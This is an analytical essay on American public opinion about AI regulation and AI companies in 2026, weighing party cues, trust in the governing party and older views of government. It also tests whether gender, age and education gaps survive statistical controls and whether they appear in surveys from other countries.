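Party cues should matter most on issues that voters know little about, such as AI regulation. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* argues that Trump's action against state AI laws clarified the alignments within each party and prompted people to consider where they stood. Opinion of AI companies moved as this account predicts. The Washington Times (2026) links the growing party gap in the companies' reputations to an administration that promotes AI and deregulation, and Axios suggests that Trump's embrace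 of AI may have reassured his supporters.

Experiments on other issues show that cues can strongly affect opinion. Particle.news' *New Poll Shows Trump Endorsement Drives Supporters to Accept Higher Taxes* describes a randomised experiment by Politico and the polling firm Public First. The median Trump supporter would accept about $65 a month more in taxes for a bill Trump endorsed, and on some measures his backing had more than twice the effect of other Republicans' backing. Ma and Miles (2025) varied the parties' positions on an imaginary trade agreement. Support fell significantly when people learned that their own party opposed the deal or that the other party supported it.

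A cue from Trump can move Democrats as well as Republicans. *Poll*, a summary of another Politico experiment, reports that his endorsement hurt House candidates overall, because it repelled voters who had backed Kamala Harris, his Democratic opponent in 2024, more than it attracted his own. Similar reactions could explain why Democrats became more wary of AI companies while Republicans became less so.

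Policy can matter more to voters than cues from party leaders. *Causal Effects of a Trump Endorsement on Voter Preferences* reports an experiment in which Republicans gave more weight to a candidate's policies than to Trump's endorsement. The endorsement clearly affected voters in both parties when the candidate held unorthodox positions.

No published experiment seems to have attached party labels to an AI policy. The closest is *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* (Wang, 2026), a registered trial that planned to recruit 600 to 800 people between August and November 2026. It randomly assigns them to reflect on their economic identity, their cultural identity or neither, then measures their support for AI policies and how they would divide $100 among four organisations. The trial will test whether thinking about identity changes opinions on AI, but not the effect of hearing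 from Trump.

Two ordinary polls allow a rough comparison of Republican support with and without Trump's name. In ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), which an advocacy group commissioned in May, 750 Republican voters were told that Trump was considering a plan for the government to test advanced AI systems for national security risks before their release, and 77% supported it. Star-Telegram reports that 64% of Republicans were in favour when the AI Policy Institute asked about a formal government review of advanced models. Trump's name may account for some of the 13-point difference, but so may the mention of national security. In another AI Policy Institute question, on mandatory safety tests, Republican support was 72%, only 5 points lower than in the ARI poll.

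Voters also can't follow a cue that hasn't reached them, and many Republicans had not received a clear one. In mid-September 2026, *Trump and AI* asked likely voters whether Trump put innovation or safety first. Among Republicans, 42% said innovation, 28% said safety and 30% were not sure. Among Democrats, 63% said innovation and 3% said safety. Republicans who believe Trump already puts safety first can support both him and strict rules without feeling a conflict.

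The trend in opinion on regulation fits even less well with the idea that Republicans followed Trump. While his administration pushed deregulation, the share of Republicans telling Quinnipiac that the government was not doing enough to regulate AI barely changed, when it should have fallen if they were following him. He may still have prevented a larger rise, since the share among independents grew sharply. Party cues explain opinion of AI companies better than they explain opinion on regulation.

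### Judging whoever governs

People may answer questions about regulation by thinking about the government that would do the regulating. The best evidence is that the parties switched places on which one distrusted the government more. Pew Research Center had already found this switch by March 2025, two months after the presidency changed hands. The White House did not publish its AI Action Plan, which the University of Maryland describes as opposing regulation, until that summer. Voters had heard some signals of this position by March, including Vice President Vance's speech at a February summit in Paris, but the change of president is a simpler explanation for such an early switch.

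In a related change, Republicans' average support for further development of AI rose above Democrats' in December 2024, after Trump's election but before he took office. The finding comes from Jones (2024), *Support for AI Development*, a preprint updated in June 2026, which reports a survey that has asked 11 people a day since April 2024 to rate their support from −3 to +3. Jones suggests that people may see more to gain from a powerful technology when their own party holds power, but adds that Democrats may have disliked Elon Musk's connection with AI, or Republicans may have welcomed its commercial success.

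The gap opened too early for anything Trump did in his second term to be the original cause, but the exact month is uncertain. Jones recruits about 330 people a month. If 130 of them belong to each party, the margin of error for one month's party gap is about 0.4 points on the scale, so the parties' lines may have crossed some months earlier or later. The respondents are also paid volunteers from an opt-in platform.

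If people are judging the government, party gaps should grow as questions refer more directly to those in charge. They do.

| Answer | Poll in 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety matters more than innovation | *Trump and AI*, September | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| Want more regulation of AI | Navigator Research, October | 74% | 61% | 13 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg, summer | 80% | 58% | 22 |
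| Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump | Annenberg, spring | 73% | 8% | 65 |
| Disapprove of Trump's handling of AI policy | *Trump and AI*, September | 86% | 18% | 68 |
| Disapprove of Trump's presidency | Ipsos, November | 96% | 23% | 73 |

The last row comes from an Ipsos (2026) survey taken just after the midterm elections. If everyone who disapproved of Trump, and no one else, had answered "too little", about 96% of Democrats and 23% of Republicans would have given that answer, a gap of 73 points. The actual gap was less than a third of that, mostly because many Republicans who approve of Trump also think the government has done too little. The party gap is 3 to 9 points narrower when pollsters ask what people want instead of how the government has performed. Distrust of the administration may explain that difference, though the polls also differ in their samples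 and exact questions.

The Harris question produced the widest party gap of the questions about regulation, but when the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked it about eight policy areas, the gap was smallest on AI. The gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points. In each party, 22% said Harris would have done about the same as Trump on AI, compared with 6% or 7% on immigration. Annenberg attributes this to AI being a new issue. Many voters apparently judge even a new policy by the politician behind it, but fewer do so than on issues the parties have fought over for decades.

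Trust in the governing party also cannot explain why Democrats wanted more regulation than Republicans under a Democratic president. In Fox News' 2023 poll, when Joe Biden was in office, Democrats were 11 points more likely than Republicans to call federal regulation of AI important. After the presidency changed hands, Republicans became the party with more confidence in the government, but Democrats were still keener on regulation.

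### Old arguments about government

Democrats' greater support for regulation looks less surprising given the parties' long disagreement over how far government should control business. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) studied American state legislators before ChatGPT made AI a prominent issue. They emailed a survey to 7,355 legislators in December 2021, and 129 legislative offices in 44 states completed it.

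Democrats and Republicans had similar concerns about AI but disagreed about how to regulate it. 65% of respondents said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant party difference, and 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans saw AI's social and ethical risks as a major concern. Among Democrats, 67% favored formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Another 53% of Republicans preferred less formal oversight, and 8% preferred to let the industry regulate itself. Support for building up the government's own expertise in AI was also about 31 points lower among Republicans.

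The sample included about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so the 29-point gap on formal regulation has a margin of error of about 17 points. The gap is too large to be due to chance alone, but only 2% of the legislators answered, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI. The gap appeared three years before Trump returned to office.

Jacobson and colleagues also traced four state laws and identified four triggers of party conflict: how supporters define the problem, what kind of rule they propose, which groups take part, and which existing policy area the bill falls into.

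1. In 2019 Idaho considered a bill on software that predicts whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. The first version required proof that the software was free of bias, and some Republicans denied that any bias existed. The sponsor, also a Republican, dropped that requirement and kept one that opened the software to public inspection. The legislature passed the bill unanimously.
2. Illinois passed a law in 2019, with support from both parties, that made employers tell applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews and ask for their consent. In 2021 an amendment required some employers to report the race of applicants and hires, and a small group of Republicans voted against it.
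3. Colorado's 2021 law on AI in insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote. Ten insurance associations opposed it or asked for major changes, twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, and no academics testified.
4. A year later Colorado paused new purchases of facial recognition by police and schools. This was a stricter rule, but some Republicans supported it. Six academics spoke or wrote in favour, and the companies opposing it had few allies.

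The laws are consistent with the idea that old disputes, especially about racial equality and burdens on business, divide legislators who agree about AI's general risks. The closest comparison is between Illinois's original law and its amendment, which cover the same subject. But the amendment changed both the problem addressed (from privacy to bias) and the rule (from notice to reporting), so it is unclear which change lost Republican votes. Colorado's facial recognition law is evidence against the simpler claim that Republicans reject every strict rule.

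Some business interests also supported regulation. In Idaho, a trade association for companies that insure bail payments helped to write the bill. Those companies can lose income when software leads courts to release more defendants without bail, so they had a commercial reason to restrict it. Jacobson and colleagues argue that such alliances, and agreement on mild rules, made early AI policy look bipartisan, but that this could change as bills become more demanding. They studied only bills that became law, and party conflict may have been more common over those that failed.

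Public opinion in 2026 partly matches the legislators' views. Democrats and Republicans both wanted rules for AI in political advertisements, for example, but Democrats leaned towards a ban and Republicans towards disclosure. But most Trump voters did not share the traditional Republican preference for state power. In Politico's *Poll* (2026), 59% of them wanted the federal government to set the rules for AI and 24% wanted the states to do it, compared with 51% and 27% of Harris voters.

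Long-standing disagreements about government's proper role explain why Democrats favour firmer rules whichever party governs. But such beliefs rarely change quickly, so they do not explain why confidence in the government reversed in 2025.

### Republicans against Republicans

One argument against lasting polarisation is that Republican leaders send conflicting cues. NBC News' *AI becomes a political wedge issue, creating odd bedfellows across parties* describes AI as dividing each party internally more than it divides the parties from each other. The Daily Herald names Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas and Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri among the Republicans who fear that AI's rapid growth could undermine the party's populist appeal. Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn defeated fellow Republican Ted Cruz's attempt to stop states from enforcing AI laws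 for ten years. The White House opposed an AI safety bill that a Republican had introduced in Utah.

Republican voters are divided too. In a May 2026 Politico poll, Trump voters split 42% to 42% on whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, and only 13% said the government should leave AI to the market. Those who identified with MAGA, Trump's "Make America Great Again" movement, also split 42% to 42% on whether to make AI safe even if China develops it faster or to develop it as fast as possible to beat China. Among Trump's other voters, 54% chose safety. These voters were also more likely than MAGA voters to expect AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates (51% against 42%).

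These differences also support the cue account, since the people closest to Trump hold views closest to his. But voters who already liked his approach to business and technology may be more likely to call themselves MAGA, so the poll cannot show that he changed anyone's mind. Even his most committed supporters accept his policy only in part. In an October CNBC poll described in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026), nearly 55% of MAGA supporters wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulations, and 27% wanted a pause. Only 29% would support a data centre within 10 miles of their home, and 40% would oppose one.

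On Annenberg's summer figures, Republicans differed from each other about as much as they differed from Democrats on whether the government had done too little, because Republicans were close to evenly split. Two Republicans chosen at random would agree 51% of the time (0.58² + 0.42²), compared with 55% for a random Republican and a random Democrat, and 68% for two random Democrats.

Candidates might lose Republican votes by opposing regulation. *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism*, from the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, reports that Trump voters in Republican-leaning states were more supportive of candidates who would regulate AI companies and make them liable for harm. The institute also tested statements by public figures. Its *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* reports that 32% of American voters agreed and 31% disagreed with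 the investor Marc Andreessen that developing AI is a moral obligation. Reactions to quotations depend heavily on which passages a pollster picks, so they are weaker evidence than answers to questions about specific rules.

Democrats are not united either. Axios' *Inside Democrats AI division* describes a January 2026 letter in which 11 groups accused the leaders of a new Democratic commission on AI of close ties to technology companies and called for a break with Trump's deregulation. But Democratic voters agree with one another more than Democratic politicians do, and the average views of two parties can be far apart even if one party is badly split. The internal divisions show that Republican opinion could still move either towards the Democrats or away from them.

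Many Republicans have yet to form an opinion of Trump's record on AI. In the Ipsos survey, only 4% of them answered "don't know" about his handling of the economy, while far more were unsure about his AI policy in *Trump and AI*. Democrats may have a chance to win support from independents, who preferred them on AI in a September poll reported in Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026). In the same poll, 71% preferred candidates who support stricter guardrails.

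### Trump's statements from September to November 2026

Trump's position on AI risk shifted several times in autumn 2026, which might have shown whether Republican voters change their views with his. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). He also argued that the United States had to beat China, according to Raw Story's *'People despise Trump' on red hot issue sweeping the nation* (2026). The same month he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "strong and smart" president, EconoTimes reported in *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

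Trump then softened his position. On 4 October he announced an AI task force, the Washington Examiner reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

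If voters take cues from the president, Republican support for safeguards should have fallen after his September remarks and risen after those in early November. If their views depend on who is in power, or on older beliefs about government, his remarks should have made little difference while he remained in office. If Republicans are too divided to respond as a group, MAGA supporters should have changed their views more than other Republicans.

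No poll seems to show such a response. The nearest comparison is between two polls that worded the question differently. The share putting safety or the public interest before innovation was 4 points lower among Republicans and 3 points lower among Democrats in *Trump and AI*, taken one and two days after the "hoax" remark, than in the Fox News poll of May. Both differences are within the margin of error, and a cue from Trump should not have moved the two parties in the same direction.

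His own ratings are no clearer. In mid-September, 19% of likely voters approved of his AI policy and 52% disapproved. In an early November Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters, 26% approved and 56% disapproved, EconoTimes reports. Among respondents with a view, approval was 27% in the first poll and 32% in the second. The pollsters, populations and questions differed, so the rise is too small to attribute to his softer tone. Both polls came before his 19 November remark.

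Even a clear change in opinion would have been hard to attribute to Trump. Leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown in September, as Ortutay and Sanders report, and data centres had become an issue in major campaigns. Trump's statements were also inconsistent, so voters who heard several may have had no single cue to follow.

Jones's daily survey was due to continue throughout this period, but it could detect only a large response by Republicans from one month to the next. With about 130 Republicans a month, a month-to-month change would have a margin of error of about 0.4 points, almost as large as the fall in support among all respondents over the survey's first 25 months, from 0.99 to 0.46. Reducing the margin to 0.1 points would take about 16 times as many respondents.

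## Whether the divides survive statistical controls and appear in other countries

Some of the divides may be composition effects. For example, more women than men are Democrats, so part of the gender gap could be a party gap. Statistical controls can test for this. Surveys in other countries are a further check, since American party affiliation cannot explain the same gap in Greece or Japan.

### How much of the gender gap is party

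In the March 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 44% of women and 32% of men were very concerned about AI, as were 49% of Democrats, 28% of Republicans and 42% of independents. Suppose that women are 10 points more likely than men to be Democrats and 10 points less likely to be Republicans. Even if gender itself made no difference, more women than men would then be very concerned:

0.10 × (49 − 28) = 2.1 points

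Party would account for about 2 of the 12 points between women and men.

The 10 points are an assumption, but data from recent polls can replace it. In AIPI's *Generic Toplines* (2026), a January web poll of 2,830 likely voters, women made up 59% of Democrats, 51% of Republicans and 46% of independents. The table converts these figures into the shares of women and of men who belong to each group, assuming the three groups were equal in size, which is consistent with women's 52% share of the whole sample. The last column applies Quinnipiac's figure for each party to both women and men.

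| | Democrats | Republicans | Independents | Very concerned if only party mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 38% | 33% | 29% | 40.1% |
| Men | 28% | 34% | 38% | 39.2% |

Party differences alone would produce a gender gap of less than 1 point. Women were about 9 points more likely than men to be Democrats but hardly less likely to be Republicans, and more of the men were independents, who worry nearly as much as Democrats. The same calculation gives 2 points with AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), a smaller poll from June in which women were 64% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans. AIPI polls volunteers who are likely to vote, while Quinnipiac polls all adults, but correcting for that would hardly change the result. Party could explain the whole gender gap only if women were 57 points more likely than men to be Democrats and 57 points less likely to be Republicans.

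Gender explains just as little of the party gap. Women made up a larger share of Democrats than of Republicans, by 8 points in January and 17 points in June. Multiplied by the 12-point gender gap, those differences account for 1 or 2 of the 21 points between the parties.

Education cannot explain the gender gap in strong concern, because graduates and non-graduates were almost equally likely to be very concerned. Age is also unlikely to explain it, since the generations from Gen Z to the baby boomers differed by no more than 4 points. Party doesn't explain the gap on Pew's concern question either, at least in 2025, because Pew Research Center (2025) found that Republicans and Democrats were equally concerned that June.

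### Several traits at once

These calculations handle one trait at a time, while a regression can handle many. It estimates how much answers differ between people who differ in one trait but match on all the others in the model. This estimate, called a coefficient, is in the units of the survey's answer scale, so coefficients from different surveys are not directly comparable.

*Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* has the most complete set of controls. Its analysis of Pew's August 2024 survey controls for AI use, age, race, education, income and ideology, though not party. With these controls, women's odds of giving a more negative forecast were about 1.6 times men's (a log-odds coefficient of 0.47). Without any controls, men's odds of expecting AI to be good for the country were about twice women's in the same survey. The two ratios are only loosely comparable, because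 the first covers the whole range of answers, but a gap clearly remained after the controls.

Three other studies publish coefficients for several traits.

- *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* reports a survey of 1,330 American adults in May 2024. They rated their concern from 1 to 7 about eight possible developments, such as fake photos swaying an election or robots caring for the elderly.
- Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, asked 2,002 British adults in December 2025 to move a slider between 0 (chatbots will do more harm than good) and 100 (more good than harm).
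- Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, Britain, China, Germany, India, South Africa and the United States, also in December 2025. They asked how far people agreed, from 1 to 7, that AI requires regulation.

All three samples were opt-in. In the table, "none" means no statistically significant difference, and a dash means the published model did not include the trait.

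| Trait | *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*: concern | Enock and Margetts: more good than harm | Lundgren and Tallberg: AI requires regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Women +0.27 | Men +7.35 | None |
| Age | – | +1.65 per decade | 65 and over about +0.6, compared with 18–34 |
| Education | None | None | High about +0.7, compared with low |
| Income | +0.04 per step | – | Rises with income |
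| Race | None | – | – |
| Party or ideology | None | +1.07 per 10 points further right | None |
| AI use | −0.26 | Regular users +18.90 | – |

The gender divide is the most robust. British men were more positive than British women who used chatbots about as often, and their odds of worrying about the risks were 0.71 times women's. In the American study, being a woman raised concern by as much as using AI lowered it. Women's support for developing AI further was also 0.36 points lower on a seven-point scale, and they were less inclined to think the benefits outweigh the risks.

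After statistical controls, more educated Americans were no less concerned about AI, but they were still more likely to think that its benefits outweigh the risks. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), which uses surveys from 2022 and 2023, similarly found that more educated officials were more likely to expect AI to improve transport, but also more worried about surveillance. Graduates in Quinnipiac's polling were also more excited than other people and just as concerned.

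The age gap even reverses among British people who used chatbots about equally often, with a 70-year-old almost 7 points more positive than a 30-year-old. The sample may explain part of this. Enock and Margetts recruited through Prolific, a website where people sign up to take studies, and 93% of their respondents had used a chatbot, compared with 58% in an Ipsos study of the British public that they cite. Pensioners who take online surveys are probably more at ease with technology than other pensioners.

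The American study's finding of no party effect is out of date. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that confidence in AI to act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats between late 2024 and August 2026, and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. Pooling the two surveys would show almost no party effect, because Democrats were 11 points more confident in the first and Republicans were 12 points more confident in the second.

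Race is the hardest divide to judge because the American study compared white respondents with everyone else, grouping Asian and Black adults together even though their views differ widely. Pew's finding that Asian adults' optimism survives controls is better evidence.

Even together, these traits are weak predictors of any one person's attitudes. Rafe and colleagues used gender, age, education, income, race, region, party, ideology and type of community to predict which of their four groups a respondent belonged to. The model's pseudo-R², which is 0 when the traits don't improve the prediction, was only 0.025. The researchers also found that the effect of age was not linear. A model that assumes a fixed change per decade of age, like the British one, would miss the pattern in Pew's 2026 survey, where the youngest and oldest adults were both more concerned than the middle-aged.

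### When a control removes what it should measure

Party and race are reasonable things to control for, because AI changes nobody's race and few people's party. AI use is different, because it may be one of the ways in which gender affects opinion. Controlling for it then removes that part of the gap:

whole gap = gap between equal users + difference in use × effect of use

The British coefficients show how much this can matter. Suppose that 75% of 30-year-olds and 45% of 70-year-olds used chatbots every week. Lower use would make the older group 5.7 points less positive (0.30 × 18.9), while the 40-year age difference would make it 6.6 points more positive. Overall, the older group would be about 1 point more positive than the younger. Both figures are correct, but a politician who wants to know what older voters think needs the 1-point difference, because the 6.6-point difference applies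 only between people with the same chatbot use.

The problem is worse if opinion also affects use, as Stephany and Duszynski argue it does among women. In an extreme case, everyone who scores above 50 on the slider uses chatbots and nobody below 50 does. A comparison of male and female users would then leave out everyone with a low opinion of AI, and would find a much smaller gender gap than exists in the population.

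Controlling for attitudes can also remove part of the gap being measured. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* controls for agreement that scientists should understand all future problems before they release more AI applications, which is nearly a question about the danger of AI. The 0.27-point difference for women therefore leaves out much of their caution, and the full gap is probably wider.

After controlling for how risky people thought AI was and how much they knew about it, Lundgren and Tallberg found no difference between women and men in support for regulation. People who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive, so women may still want more regulation overall if they see more risk. The "none" for gender in the table therefore doesn't show that women and men want the same rules.

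The results also depend on how researchers measure knowledge and use. In the Rutgers survey, 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59% of all adults. But when asked to judge 12 statements about AI, daily users got 49% right and all adults 48%. Controlling for self-rated knowledge would thus mostly control for confidence, which is higher among men. In the same survey, 48% of daily users and 50% of all adults were worried, so controlling for daily use could hardly change any gap in worry. The much larger effect of use in Britain may reflect the slider, on which people weighed good against harm. Regular users may see more good without seeing much less harm.

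Researchers can avoid most of this confusion by publishing estimates both with and without controls for AI use and related attitudes. The studies in the table report only estimates with these controls.

### Age gaps in other countries

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports answers to Pew's concern question in 25 countries. Pew and its partners interviewed people in 24 of them between January and April 2025, and Pew surveyed Americans that June. Half of Americans were more concerned than excited, compared with a median of 34% across the 25 countries. The table shows the share who were more concerned, by age, in ten countries.

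| Country | 18–34 | 50 and over | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 18% | 59% | 41 |
| Brazil | 32% | 60% | 28 |
| Italy | 34% | 58% | 24 |
| Japan | 14% | 38% | 24 |
| France | 25% | 42% | 17 |
| Canada | 36% | 51% | 15 |
| United Kingdom | 31% | 46% | 15 |
| Germany | 20% | 35% | 15 |
| South Africa | 26% | 35% | 9 |
| United States | 47% | 54% | 7 |

Older people were more concerned than younger people in most of the 25 countries. Pew charts 19 countries with a statistically significant age gap, and the gap is smallest in the US because young Americans are unusually concerned. Across the 19 countries, the median share who were concerned was 44% among people aged 50 and over and 25% among those under 35. In the US, the shares were 54% and 47%, and no other country on the chart had a higher share among under-35s.

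The United States had become such an exception only recently. In August 2024 its oldest adults were 20 points more concerned than its youngest, a typical gap by international standards, though Pew's age bands were slightly different. Any explanation for older people's worry must therefore also apply in Japan and Brazil, and lack of familiarity is a plausible one. The rise in concern among young Americans must be due to something that happened in the United States, or happened there first. The foreign figures stop in April 2025, before much of the American rise, so concern may since have risen among young people elsewhere too.

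Young Canadians also faced a poor job market, but only 36% of Canadians under 35 were mainly concerned about AI in early 2025. This suggests that a shortage of jobs does not turn young people against AI unless they blame AI for it. But a similar share of young Americans may have been mainly concerned a few months before Pew surveyed them, so the difference in timing weakens this argument.

Less time online does not fully explain older people's worry. In Greece, 20% of people who are online almost constantly were mainly concerned, compared with 52% of those online less often. Even if every young Greek and no older Greek were online almost constantly, that would produce an age gap of 32 points, but the actual gap was 41. The subgroups are small, so chance could account for some of the remaining 9 points. However, older people in ten of the countries, including Greece, were more likely than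 younger people to give no answer, and Pew includes them in its percentages. The age gap in those countries would be wider among people who gave an answer.

### Gender and education in other countries

Women were more likely than men to be mainly concerned in only some of the 25 countries. The surveys could easily have missed a modest gap in the others, because a typical national sample of about 1,200 people gives the gender gap a margin of error of more than 5 points even before weighting. In Britain, 47% of women and 32% of men were mainly concerned. American parties and health insurance cannot explain that gap, but women's jobs, attitudes to risk and experience of technology could. If some countries have no gap, a fixed difference between the sexes is a poor explanation.

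People with less education were more likely to be mainly concerned in about half of the countries. They were again less likely to answer in several of them, so the true divide is probably somewhat wider. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* concludes that younger, more educated and male respondents tend to be more positive whatever AI is used for. Quinnipiac's poll therefore looks unusual in showing almost no education gap in strong concern.

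Views of military AI vary with gender and age in similar ways in the United States and abroad. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries. After controls for people's views of AI's benefits and risks, men were slightly more supportive of military AI than women, by 0.10 points. Support also rose by 0.13 points for each standard deviation of age, typically about 15 years. Education made no difference. Quinnipiac found the same three results in the United States when it asked about AI that selects military targets. Distrust of an American president may strengthen opposition among women and young people, but it is unlikely to be the only cause.

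American graduates are keener on regulation than other Americans, but the seven-country study suggests that wanting government control of AI is not the same as wanting to slow it down. In one part of the study, Lundgren and Tallberg had respondents choose between pairs of hypothetical policies. They compared people who had a high level of education, a high income and a professional or managerial job with people who had none of these. The privileged group's preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 points weaker, and its preference for government over company control was 8.6 points stronger. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, and 39% of all their respondents failed an attention check, although the main results held when those people were excluded.

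### Which party divides are American

In most of the countries that Poushter and colleagues studied, supporters of the governing party were more likely than other people to trust their country to regulate AI. Republicans' higher trust in 2025 fits this pattern. People in many countries seem to judge a regulator by who is running it, so the American result can be explained without reference to Trump's views of AI.

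Political ideology is a less reliable predictor of attitudes to AI. Lundgren and Tallberg found no link between ideology and support for regulation. British people on the right were slightly more positive about chatbots than those on the left, while older American research found conservatives more negative. This variation suggests that ideology has no fixed connection with views of AI.

The wide American gap over whether the government is doing enough may therefore have more to do with the country's particular parties than with left and right in general. The evidence is indirect, because the seven-country survey measured whether people thought AI needs regulation, not whether they thought their government had provided it, and averaging seven countries can hide a divide in one. Democrats and Republicans differ little on some questions about whether regulation is needed. In the Rutgers survey,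 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation. A better test would be to ask voters in several countries both questions before and after a change of government. If supporters of the losing party abroad also start to say that the government is doing too little about AI, the American gap is an ordinary effect of losing power. If they only lose trust in the regulator, the cause is more likely to be what American parties have come to stand for.
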